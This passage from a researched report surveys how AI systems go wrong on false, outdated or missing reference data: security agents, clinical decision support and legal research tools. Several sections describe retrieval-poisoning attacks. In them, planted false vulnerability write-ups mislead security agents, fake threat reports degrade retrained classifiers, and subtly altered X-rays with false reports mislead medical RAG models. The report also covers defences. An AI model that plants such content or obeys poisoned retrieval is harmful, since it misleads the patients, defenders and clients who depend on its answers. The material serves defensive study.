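L1 claims are "code-verifiable", and agents almost never adopted false ones. L2 claims are "knowledge-verifiable", and whether agents adopted false ones depended on the model. L3 claims are "runtime-dependent", meaning that checking them requires running the software or inspecting the exact version. Agents adopted false L3 claims almost every time, and none attempted such a check.

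The level depends on both the claim and the agent. The Redis claim was L3 for the earlier model and L2 for Opus 4.6. A better model can recognise more false claims from memory, but it cannot use evidence it hasn't been given. Newer models have probably learned about the React and SharePoint flaws by now, so for them the danger now lies in flaws that appeared after their training.

The same reasoning applies to indicator lists. An alert may show that a laptop contacted a domain, but it rarely contains proof that the domain is harmless or malicious. Unless a triage agent can inspect the domain or consult independent sources, an entry about it is an L3 claim, and the agent has little choice but to believe the feed.

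Two defences worked under certain conditions. One, "verification prompting", tells the agent to treat claims it cannot check as unconfirmed. On five runtime-dependent challenges where the agent could fall back on the source code, it cut adoption of false claims from 100% to zero or close to it. Without such evidence, the instruction can make an agent more cautious but cannot supply the right answer.

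The other defence, multi-source retrieval, has the agent fetch several documents and compare them. It substantially reduced adoption when the collection also held correct write-ups on the same point, but failed when there were none, which is common in the first days after someone discloses a flaw. Park and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to these defences, for instance by publishing several false texts that agree with one another.

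An operator could restrict the agent to established sources. This would do little harm for an old flaw such as Log4Shell, but for a new one the agent would lose the fresh information that makes it useful. The researchers recommend that an agent look for more evidence or pass the decision to a person when its plan rests mainly on a claim it cannot verify.

The study is better evidence for the general pattern than for its exact boundaries. It used one agent design, and its result of seven adopted claims out of eight recent vulnerabilities comes from a small sample. The researchers also assigned the levels of the real vulnerabilities partly from the results, so the near-universal adoption at L3 partly reflects how they assigned the levels. A firmer test would have other people assign the levels before any agent runs. One practice challenge shows why this matters. The researchers list its false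 claim about a database as runtime-dependent, and models adopted the claim when handed the write-up, but in the full set-up the agent found code that refuted it.

The researchers also withheld correct write-ups in some tests to create the information monopoly. Those results show what happens when no correct text competes with a false one, but they provide little evidence of how often that situation arises.

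### Genuine reports that models misread

An AI system can also produce a false entry from a true report. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 genuine reports on attack campaigns. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had more than 21,000. Earlier studies had reported high accuracy, but mostly on single sentences or short paragraphs.

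The models had to name the attacker group, the start of the campaign, the vulnerabilities it exploited and the methods of entry. Without examples in the prompt, they found 87% to 90% of the CVE numbers, but 28% to 33% of those they returned were wrong. They missed 17% to 26% of the methods of entry. Real reports often mention other groups and earlier campaigns for comparison, and the models confused these with the attack the report was about.

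A patching list built this way would omit some exploited flaws and include irrelevant ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the CVE numbers somewhat more accurate. Fine-tuning lowered the share of CVE numbers found to between 63% and 69%, although it made Gemini much better at identifying methods of entry.

Discarding answers in which the model has little confidence catches such errors only if confidence tracks accuracy. Mezzi and colleagues measured the average gap between the two in GPT-4o, where zero is perfect. For CVE numbers the gap was 0.28, and it rose to 0.35 with examples in the prompt, so a confidence threshold would be a poor filter. They also criticise the models for giving different answers to repeated questions, but this matters less for extraction, where scores varied by no more than about two percentage points over ten repetitions.

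All three models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better on long documents. But ThreatCluster, a website that summarises security news, describes research covering GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 that found models relied on spurious correlations and generalised poorly to new threats. An operator can repeat Mezzi and colleagues' test on its own system with a few dozen full-length reports that analysts have already annotated.

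### Generated reports that pass as real

Language models have also made convincing false reports easy to produce. For *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on security texts and found that people could not tell its output from genuine threat intelligence, whether or not they had a background in computer science. The result applies only to judgement by reading. An analyst can also look up a CVE number or ask the supposed victim, and those checks become more important as false reports get harder to recognise from the writing.

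Automated filters have trouble with the even simpler task of recognising whether a text is about security. Shafee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 11,074 real tweets about security so that they kept the vocabulary and form but no longer concerned security. In one example, an alert about "remote code execution" becomes a notice about a "remote configuration expansion" module, with a score of 10 out of 10. A specialised classifier wrongly labelled 97% of the rewritten tweets as being about security, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 68% for GPT-5-mini. Rates were similar for longer passages based on threat reports.

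These percentages come from classifiers that were tested on recognising a topic, so they don't measure the share of false reports that get through. Even a perfect topic filter would pass a made-up warning about a real product, because the warning is about security. Three security professionals also reviewed the rewritten tweets and rejected 1,340 of them as unconvincing. The reviewers knew that all the tweets were fake and judged only how closely they resembled real ones, so the remaining tweets would not necessarily deceive an analyst.

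The experiment does show how errors can build up. Many systems retrain their classifier on alerts that analysts have confirmed. Shafee and colleagues simulated this by adding 9,402 of the fake texts, labelled as genuine, to the training data in seven rounds. The classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed texts and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was still about 0.90 after 4,500 fakes but had fallen to 0.57 by the end. An operator who watched only the first rounds would have seen little reason to stop. The researchers recommend a separate step to verify texts before they reach the dashboard or the training data.

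### When entries stop coming or arrive incomplete

Loss of funding can threaten these feeds, as can attackers and careless models. Security tools around the world use CVE numbers to refer to the same flaw, and MITRE runs the CVE programme with US government money. In April 2025 that funding nearly ran out. The government extended it at the last minute, but many experts were already criticising the programme as a single point of failure, as O'Flaherty (2026) recounts in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*. If the programme had stopped, existing records would still have been correct, but new flaws would have had no common name.

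The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which sponsors the programme, has since proposed reforms. In June 2026, lawmakers were planning an amendment to the 2027 defence bill that would write CISA's role into law, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In September, CISA published a framework for improving CVE data quality as volumes rise, which covers the programme's governance, participants and data infrastructure as well as the content of the records, according to *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026).

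The number of new CVEs has risen faster than forecasters expected. O'Flaherty reports more than 67,000 by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. By 18 November the total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). If both counts use the same method, about 33,000 were added in two months, roughly twice the monthly rate earlier in the year. O'Flaherty attributes the growth to researchers using AI to find flaws.

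The NVD had fallen behind well before then. On 15 April 2026, NIST gave up its goal of analysing every CVE, after submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). "Our ability to keep up is just not there", the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said that day, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. Analysts now prioritise flaws by risk.

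Under the new rules reported by The Hacker News (2026), NIST has moved its backlog of unanalysed flaws from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, except those in the catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It reanalyses a changed record only if the change materially affects the details its analysts add. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE number has supplied one. Users can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular flaw.

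If an AI system ranks flaws by their NVD entries and treats a missing score as a low one, a serious flaw with no score drops to the bottom of the patching list, even though every entry in the feed is authentic and contains no false statements. The operator's software should treat an empty field as unknown and check another source or refer the flaw to a person. The end of routine second scores also removes a check on software makers. When a maker issues the CVE number for a flaw in its own product, its rating may now be the only one in the database.

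To help it catch up, NIST asked the public in August 2026 how to rebuild the NVD for an age of AI, posing 30 questions with a deadline of 13 October (Poireault). It has also begun using a new tool at the NVD and announced a webinar on the early results (NIST, 2026). Until the analysts catch up, many new flaws will have a CVE number and a short description but little independent detail. An agent assessing whether such a flaw is exploitable will have to rely on whatever write-ups it can find, and a false one may go uncontradicted for longer.

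## Clinical guidelines and drug databases: what a changed rule does

An AI security agent sometimes rejects a false write-up because it conflicts with the model's existing knowledge. Rule-based clinical decision support has no such check and applies whatever values it has loaded. The best-documented failures in this field came from a disputed vaccination schedule, an accidental edit and changed drug codes, and none involved an attacker.

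### From a committee's vote to a reminder on the screen

According to *Importance of Clinical Decision Support (CDS)* (Coyle, 2026), ACIP's advice normally reaches doctors through CDC's schedule, the CDSi rules that CDC derives from it, and the products that software makers build on those rules. These products include the record systems of hospitals and practices as well as immunization registries, which collect vaccination records from many clinics.

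The vaccination engine inside such a product checks whether the timing and spacing of a patient's past doses make them valid (evaluation) and works out which vaccines the patient needs next and when (forecasting).

Changing one value in CDC's tables can remove a patient's vaccine reminder. CDC used to recommend two or three doses of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, and its January 2026 schedule recommended one. For a 13-year-old who had a single dose last year, the engine forecasts another dose under the older value but treats the series as complete under the newer one. The reminder disappears, although nothing in the child's record or the engine's code has changed.

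Each recommendation also belongs to a category. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Request for Information* (2026), a routine recommendation covers everyone in an age group, and a risk-based one covers people with particular risk factors. Under "shared clinical decision-making", the doctor and the patient or parent decide case by case. CDC tells doctors that the default for the first two is to vaccinate, but for shared decisions "there is no default". If a vaccine moves from routine to shared decision-making, it stays on the schedule, but a record system that sends reminders only when the default is to vaccinate will stop sending them for that vaccine.

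### The childhood schedule of 2026

CDC has published a childhood schedule every year since 1995. ACIP usually voted on the next year's version in the autumn, and CDC's director decided whether to adopt it. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of ACIP and later appointed others. In December, President Trump told HHS and CDC to compare the schedule with those of other developed countries. CDC's acting director approved a new schedule on 5 January 2026 without the usual ACIP process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026).

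These were the changes that federal officials made themselves, with their likely effect on software:

| Vaccine | Recommendation in January 2025 | Schedule of January 2026 | Likely effect in a record system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis A, meningococcal ACWY | All children | Children at high risk; shared decision for the rest | Routine reminders stop for most children |
| Rotavirus, influenza | All children | Shared decision | Routine reminders stop |
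| HPV | Two or three doses | One dose | A child with one dose counts as complete |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | Infants whose mothers' vaccination does not protect them, listed under "all children" | The same infants, listed as a high-risk group | Only the label changes |

The schedule also included the changes that Kennedy's ACIP had recommended for hepatitis B and COVID-19 vaccines in 2025. A program that compares the old and new tables would flag the RSV and rotavirus entries alike, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge which differences matter. CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* describes a reduction from 17 recommended immunizations to 11, although every vaccine stayed on the schedule. An AI-generated summary that gave only the totals could make a parent think CDC had withdrawn six vaccines.

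Tracy Beth Høeg of the Food and Drug Administration and Martin Kulldorff of HHS set out the government's reasons in an assessment. They argued that the US recommended more childhood doses than its peers and singled out the vaccines that at least one of 20 other developed countries does not recommend. They believed that leaving more decisions to families and doctors would strengthen informed consent and help restore public trust. They also considered the safety evidence inadequate and asked for more placebo-controlled trials and more studies of the schedule as a whole. They pointed out that little research had followed the Institute of Medicine's 2013 recommendation to study the whole schedule further.

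The Congressional Research Service found weaknesses in each argument. The assessment does not make clear how its authors chose the peer countries, and it contains little about disease in the United States. Rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, shows why countries' recommendations differ. Denmark does not recommend the vaccine because the disease killed only about one child there every five years. Finland, Norway and Sweden recommend it for all infants, mainly to prevent hospital stays. Before US vaccination began in 2006, rotavirus put 55,000 to 70,000 American children under five in hospital each year and killed 20 to 60.

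On trust, the assessment cites no evidence that weaker recommendations lead more people to vaccinate. On safety, the Congressional Research Service replies that every vaccine on the schedule has been tested in clinical trials, and that giving a control group only a placebo is often unethical when an effective vaccine exists. It accepts that very rare side effects are hard to study and that some vaccine scientists also want more research on them.

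Medical societies opposed the new schedule and published their own, which some states adopted. One of these societies, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the professional body for US children's doctors, also sued the government together with other medical groups.

On 16 March, district judge Brian Murphy blocked the January schedule, restoring the May 2025 version as the official schedule. He also set aside ACIP's votes under Kennedy and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. According to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026), Murphy concluded that Kennedy had ignored a law requiring balanced advisory committees and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people.

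On 29 April the government appealed the ban on the 13 appointees but not the suspension of the schedule. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer said ACIP could not meet because a court might block any new appointees as well. The chief appeals judge criticised Murphy's order for not explaining why the ban was legally justified, while the medical groups' lawyer defended it as a protection for public health.

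Trump has signed two executive orders on the schedule since the ruling. In the first, on 29 May, he called the assessment and its proposed schedule a "guiding resource" and told CDC and ACIP to update the schedule as far as the law allows. In the second, on 10 August, he called for fewer recommendations and for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot, and pressed states to loosen their vaccine requirements (Mosbergen, *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, 2026). The AAP objected that the second order lacks scientific backing and leaves children open to preventable diseases (Texas Public Radio, *Trump order scales back childhood vaccines, drawing pediatricians' opposition*, 2026).

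KFF, a health policy research organisation, predicted no immediate or sweeping effect in *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). Courts had blocked similar actions, and states were increasingly separating their own policies from federal advice. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that CDC's work on vaccine recommendations had stopped by late September. ACIP had not met since Murphy's ruling and had cancelled two meetings.

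### Why the newest schedule was the wrong one

CDC published the January schedule, so the schedule would have passed any check on its origin. It would also have passed CDC's test cases if CDC had updated them to match. A hospital that loaded the new rules in February would have had no technical reason to stop using them on 16 March, because the court changed the schedule's status but not the files the hospital already held.

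A hospital could learn of the ruling from staff who followed the case, or it could wait for CDC to revise its tables. Version 4.65, which reversed changes for two vaccines because of a legal stay, came out in August. If that stay was Murphy's, the correction came about five months after the ruling.

The case is also difficult for assistants that retrieve guideline documents. A common way to avoid superseded guidelines is to prefer the most recent version, but here the most recent schedule, from January, had been suspended, and the version in force dated from the previous May. The executive order of 29 May is newer than both and refers to the January schedule with approval. A model that read both schedules and the order, but not the court's ruling, could reasonably give the wrong answer. CorruptRAG's false texts work by describing the right answer as outdated, and genuine documents could have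 the same effect here.

A guideline's publication date therefore does not show its legal status or when that status began. To keep suspended versions out of answers, it is safer to exclude them from the assistant's default search than to delete them, because a doctor may later need the January rules to find out why a child seen in February got no reminder.

Different authorities can also have different schedules in force at once. Coyle, who works at the American Immunization Registry Association, warned in March that some systems could not run more than one schedule and that adapting software to each variation was expensive. Whether a child counts as "up to date" may then depend on the state or the software. If a family moves, a record that was complete in the old system could be incomplete in the new one, even though both systems work as intended.

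If a system can hold only one schedule, it has to use that schedule for every patient, including those covered by another state's policy. Clinicians should choose the schedule, and the operator should record the choice so that a later reviewer does not mistake it for a fault. The association planned to post different rule sets side by side and to preserve copies of CDC's supporting data. Such copies let an operator see what CDC published even if CDC later removes it from its site.

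Brown (2026) reported in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many pediatricians no longer felt able to send families to CDC for information and that some were writing their own guidance. A vaccination engine can use this guidance only after someone turns it into rules. If each software maker does this separately, the inconsistent translations that led CDC to start CDSi could return.

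Federal and state laws use CDC or ACIP recommendations to determine what private insurers must cover, when manufacturers have legal protection, and whether pharmacists may give a vaccine. A hospital that switches its vaccine reminders to the AAP's schedule may therefore still need the CDC's to work out who pays.

While ACIP is halted, an operator cannot tell from an unchanged feed alone whether the existing advice is still sound or the committee cannot meet. The categories may also change, since HHS asked the public in August whether it should adopt additional or different ones. An engine that treated an unfamiliar category as "not recommended" would drop those vaccines from its reminders without reporting an error. Operators can check for this in advance by giving a test copy of the engine a made-up category.

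### Drug codes that change underneath an alert

Hospitals also write many alerts of their own, and these often depend on drug lists that someone else maintains. An alert's rule refers to a drug by its code, or to a group such as "beta-blockers", and another system defines that code or group. A change in that system can break the alert even if nobody edits the rule.

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two of which began in another system.

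| Alert | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid monitoring for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | Another system changed its internal identifier for the drug | The alert stopped |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin | An external drug classification system malfunctioned | The alert suggested these drugs to patients already taking one |
| Lead screening for children | Someone edited the rule by accident | The alert stopped |
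| Various alerts | The hospital upgraded its record software | Many false alerts appeared |

The first two failures had opposite effects. Amiodarone can damage the thyroid, so doctors test patients who take it. The alert's rule presumably still searched for the old identifier, found no patients with it and so never fired. An alert that recommends an antiplatelet drug has to exclude patients who already take one. When the classification failed, the exclusion evidently failed too, and the alert appeared for the wrong patients.

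Doctors can see and report an inappropriate alert, but they have little reason to notice a missing one. Wright and colleagues found missing alerts particularly hard to detect and noted that malfunctions often last a long time. One remedy is to plot how often each alert fires and investigate sudden drops. False alerts also do harm by adding to alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many irrelevant warnings that they begin to ignore them.

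A correct drug classification can still cause an alert to fail. Suppose a hospital wants to remind doctors to prescribe a beta-blocker after certain heart attacks, unless the patient already takes one. Timolol is a beta-blocker that many people use as eye drops for glaucoma. If the drug database vendor groups drugs by ingredient, a patient who uses only the drops counts as already treated, and no reminder appears. The alert's builder needed a group limited to tablets. A later reclassification by the vendor could create the same gap in an alert that had worked for years.

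The researchers surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software, to gauge how common malfunctions were elsewhere. Of the respondents, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds experienced them at least once a year. The researchers called the survey preliminary, and officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to respond. The figures also include malfunctions from every cause, such as upgrades and accidental edits, so they do not show how often outside data caused them.

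The study is ten years old, but the dependence it describes still exists wherever an alert uses codes that another organisation controls. When a new drug file arrives, a hospital can list every code that has disappeared or changed group, then find the alerts that use those codes. Testing each important alert on a few invented patients would catch more errors. The test should include a patient who ought to trigger the alert and one who ought not to, because a test with only the first kind would have missed the antiplatelet error.

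### Poisoned medical references

Medical RAG systems are also at risk of retrieval poisoning, on top of these ordinary failures. Researchers have shown that planted evidence can mislead models that reason about clinical text, and a newer experiment extends this finding to medical images.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a system that finds stored images resembling a patient's scan and gives the accompanying reports to a model. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on two collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue images. They planted 40 false entries in each collection, fewer than 1% of the total. Their attacker did not know what users would ask, unlike most attackers in earlier experiments of this kind, but did need a sample of the collection.

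Chest X-rays look much alike, so a few genuine images that the researchers had altered imperceptibly could come up in searches for many different patients. Models often correct blatant medical errors because they conflict with what the models learned in training, so the attack's false reports stayed within the range of normal clinical disagreement. For example, they described a serious finding as less urgent or replaced the diagnosis with another that can look similar on a scan.

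The results for GPT-4o with one of the search models, CLIP, show how much the effect can vary. These are its scores on yes/no questions about the two X-ray collections:

| | IU-XRay | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 67% | 24% |
| Clean collection (average) | 90% | 38% |
| Earlier text-only attack | 84% | 41% |
| New attack | 78% | 37% |

On IU-XRay, the new attack produced about 12 more wrong answers per 100 questions than the clean collection. The model still did better than with no retrieval, so an operator who checked only whether retrieval helped overall would have missed the damage. On MIMIC-CXR, the new attack lowered the score by about one point, and the score under the earlier attack was above the clean average. These differences are too small to show much about harm. GPT-4o also scored only 24% without retrieval, well below what guessing would achieve on a balanced set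 of yes/no questions, which makes that collection a doubtful measure of medical skill.

An operator can compare a stored guideline with the publisher's copy and find any sentence that differs, but a hospital's X-ray archive has no official version to compare against. Checking for plausibility is less reliable than such a comparison, for both images and guidelines. A model may recognise a tenfold overdose of a common drug, but it has little information for detecting a false dosing interval for a vaccine that regulators approved last month. The agents in *Poisoned Playbooks* had the same difficulty with flaws disclosed after their training.

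Evidence of a real attack on a clinical feed is harder to find. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 studies to construct eight scenarios, including corrupted organ transplant records and fake patient visits, all of which they describe as projections, "not documented incidents". Most of the scenarios concern training data. They conclude that an insider could compromise a model with 100 to 500 false training samples, but that figure does not apply to feeds that a system reads at run time.

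Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, partly because privacy rules make it harder to compare patients across institutions. The estimate is a judgement, since they had no real cases to measure it from. They propose running several different models and having staff investigate cases where the models disagree. They have not tested this defence, and it would give little protection against a poisoned feed that all the models use, because the models could all repeat the same false entry.

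## Statutes and regulations: what a wrong or missing provision does

The vaccination dispute left hospitals unsure which of two schedules was in force. Lawyers routinely face similar questions. The old version of a statute often still governs events that happened before it was amended, so a legal AI system may need several versions of one rule and must choose the right one for each question.

### From enactment to a database

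Acts of Congress first appear individually as pamphlets called slip laws and then, in order of enactment, in the Statutes at Large, according to Wikipedia's *Codification (law)*. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel then merges acts and amendments into the United States Code, which is organized by subject. Companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sell access to the Code along with court decisions and their own notes. The later versions are easier for an AI system to use, but they often have less legal force than the original.

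| Text | Legal status | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| US Code, 27 titles that Congress has enacted | The statute itself | Rarely necessary |
| US Code, other titles | Evidence of the law, open to challenge | Statutes at Large |
| eCFR (US federal regulations online) | Unofficial | Official edition and Federal Register |
| EU Official Journal, electronic edition | Authentic since July 2013 | Paper edition, for three issues only |
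| EU consolidated texts | No legal effect | Official Journal |

The Office's *Positive Law Codification* explains that an enacted title is a federal statute, while the other titles are editorial compilations. A court accepts a compilation's wording unless someone shows that it differs from the Statutes at Large. Title 42, which contains the section on the Strategic National Stockpile, is one of these compilations. An assistant could therefore quote it exactly and still be wrong about the law, although such discrepancies are probably rare.

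Enacting a compilation also carries a risk. In 1874, Congress enacted a restatement of federal law and repealed the originals. The restatement contained numerous errors, according to slides the Office presented in January 2026, and no original remained in force to override them.

For federal regulations, operators have to choose between an official text and a recent one. The government revises each volume of the official Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) about once a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Editors update the electronic version (eCFR) daily, and it generally runs no more than two business days behind. But the eCFR is not an official edition, and its publishers advise researchers to verify what they find there, according to its page *What is the legal status of this publication?* The publishers also keep a public list of their editorial errors, with the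 dates each one appeared and disappeared. An operator could use the list to find earlier answers from its AI system that relied on faulty text, but the list leaves out mistakes by the agencies that wrote the regulations.

The EU's legal website, EUR-Lex, publishes both the Official Journal and consolidated versions of amended acts. The consolidated versions save a model from combining an act with its amendments, but they have no legal effect. Even where the law requires publishers to authenticate online texts, a valid signature cannot give an unofficial version legal force.

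### Three meanings of "current"

A "current" provision may be the latest one enacted, the one in force today, or the one that applies to the facts of a case. Suppose a rule gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach. On 10 March the legislature shortens the limit to 24 hours, effective 1 July. A company discovers a breach on 12 May and reports it 48 hours later.

The company complied, because the 72-hour limit was still in force in May. A system that holds only the latest text would say that the report was a day late. Whether it makes this mistake depends on when the operator replaces the old text and when someone asks:

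| What the system holds | Answer in late May | Answer in August |
|---|---|---|
| Latest enacted text, replaced in March | Late (wrong) | Late (wrong) |
| Latest text in force, replaced on 1 July | On time (right) | Late (wrong) |
| Both versions, selected by the date of the breach | On time (right) | On time (right) |

In the second row, an authentic and timely update turns a right answer into a wrong one. A regression set would detect this only if it included questions about past events.

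*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) distinguishes the date on which an official system recorded a rule from the period in which the rule is in force. The period in force determines which law applies on 12 May, while the recording date lets a reviewer work out later what the feed contained when the system gave its answer. The paper also considers whether a system can name the legal event that began, ended or suspended each version. For the January vaccination schedule, those events would include the court's ruling.

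Dates alone do not always determine which version of a provision applies. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) distinguishes whether a version is formally valid from whether it applies to the facts. In the example, the amendment might contain a transitional clause that extends the new limit to breaches still under investigation on 1 July. The software would then need to read that clause as well as the date, and a lawyer might have to interpret the clause.

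Publishers also attach dates with different meanings. The eCFR's *§ 21.30 General* requires US agencies to state when a regulation takes effect. The date at the top of an EU consolidated text is the day the latest amendment in it becomes applicable. A parser that stored that day as the publication date would give the system a false history of the law.

### The missing sections of the Constitution

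On 6 August 2025, a post on X claimed that the US government had removed two sections of the Constitution from its website. The sections were missing from the Constitution Annotated, the Library of Congress's online edition, which links the text to commentary on court decisions. Library spokesman Bill Ryan said that staff updating the commentary had "inadvertently removed an XML tag", according to *U.S. Constitution's Article 1 Sections 9 And 10 WERE Deleted* (Malashenko, 2025). This blocked everything in Article I after the middle of Section 8. The missing text included limits on suspending habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) and a ban on individual states making treaties.

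The Library of Congress Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory Memorandum* (2026) gives a fuller account. On 4 August, an employee added commentary on recent Supreme Court decisions. One link, to an essay on Congress's power to raise armies, lacked a required topic tag, and the website's software did not process the rest of the article. Members of the public reported the gap on 5 August. Staff prepared a corrected file that day, but on 6 August someone accidentally overwrote it twice with the faulty one. The Library closed the incident by 4:45 that afternoon.

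By this account the fault lasted about two days. Ryan's statement gives no dates, and from web archive copies Malashenko could place the start only between 17 July and 6 August. A copy from 21 July lacked the entire Constitution. Axios' *Library of Congress blames "coding error" for missing sections of online Constitution* (2025) reported that the text was back by about 2 p.m. on 6 August, some hours before the Library closed the incident.

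Staff had a test server for previewing pages, but an employee told the Inspector General's office that the server did not always match the public site and "crashes a lot". The Library has since tightened its rules for how the files are structured.

The memorandum does not examine whether any AI system copied the shortened text. If one had, its search would have returned the next most similar passages instead of the missing sections. If a user had asked whether a state may sign a treaty, the system might have retrieved only the clause on the president's treaty power. Most models have learned enough of the Constitution in training to answer anyway, but they are much less likely to have learned a missing paragraph of a building code.

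### How often legal research tools are wrong

Even with a complete and correct database, legal AI tools make many mistakes. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three commercial RAG tools between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it refused the question or lacked citations.

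| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers:* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

*One answer can have several causes.*

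"Inapplicable authority" is the closest category to stale text, though it also covers sources from the wrong court or jurisdiction. It affected about 6% to 8% of all questions for each tool, calculated by multiplying the category's share of the tool's hallucinations by its overall hallucination rate. Westlaw's higher overall rate came mostly from reasoning errors, which better source texts would not have prevented.

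Stale rules and invented rules need different checks. Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, which anyone who looked it up would have noticed. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the real case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. A program that only confirms that citations exist would miss this error, and so would one that checks whether the database is up to date.

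Westlaw's tool also repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after it writes the answer and leaves out any that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the wrong rule stays in the answer without the citation that would have been the reader's best clue to the error.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so these rates do not describe everyday use, and LexisNexis has since released a newer version of its tool. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, which compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US research questions. The four products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi reported 80% accuracy for its own product in a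 press release, against 71% for the lawyers. But important vendors did not take part, and at least one participant kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The published results therefore cannot show whether the Lexis and Westlaw tools have improved.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems on the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the law, 8.3% to 48.3% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, and 5.3% to 27.9% contained one that the evidence contradicted. By the paper's definitions, the first figure should include the second, but for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the figures are 8.3% and 16.6%, so the 8.3% is probably too low.

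AI systems also still invent legal material. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions AI hallucinations in court filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) sets a suitable standard for new tests by counting an answer as correct only if both its statement of the law and its citations are correct.

### Questions about past law

Only three of the 317 questions in Das and colleagues' test depended on time or jurisdiction. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair built a German test in which every answer depends on the version of the law (*Asking For An Old Friend*, 2026). In one question, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law capped liability at €1 million at the time, but the cap is now €1.5 million. A model that applies the current law awards the full loss, which is €200,000 too much.

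The researchers compared models working from memory, with web search, and with a database that first discarded every version not in force on the date in the question. The table shows how often the conclusion was fully correct:

| Questions | Model | Memory | Web search | Date-filtered database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law amended after training | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
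| Earlier law, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so the memory column includes lucky guesses. On the newly amended laws, neither model gave any fully correct explanations from memory. Web search did much worse on events before late 2014, probably because search engines favour recent texts.

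The date filter was Prior and colleagues' most reliable method, but the test conditions helped it. Each question contained an explicit date, which a client's account of a dispute may not. The filter also needed an archive of past versions of the law. Germany has no official archive that software can read, so they used buzer.de, a private website.

Models may choose the wrong version of a law even when they know both. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases from around the introduction of the Civil Code in 2021. Each model's score was the number of provisions for which it chose the right version, divided by the number that either it or the court selected. Every model scored above 0.70 when the new code governed and below 0.25 when an older statute did. Applying new law to old cases accounted for 69% to 94%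 of errors.

The same models identified a provision's source statute 88% to 100% of the time, so ignorance does not explain this result. Longer reasoning rarely helped. A hint in the prompt about how laws apply over time raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42, still well below its score under the new code. It seems safer for software to select the version before the model sees the text, as Prior and colleagues' filter does, than to supply every version and rely on the model to choose.

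### False amendments and evidence of tampering

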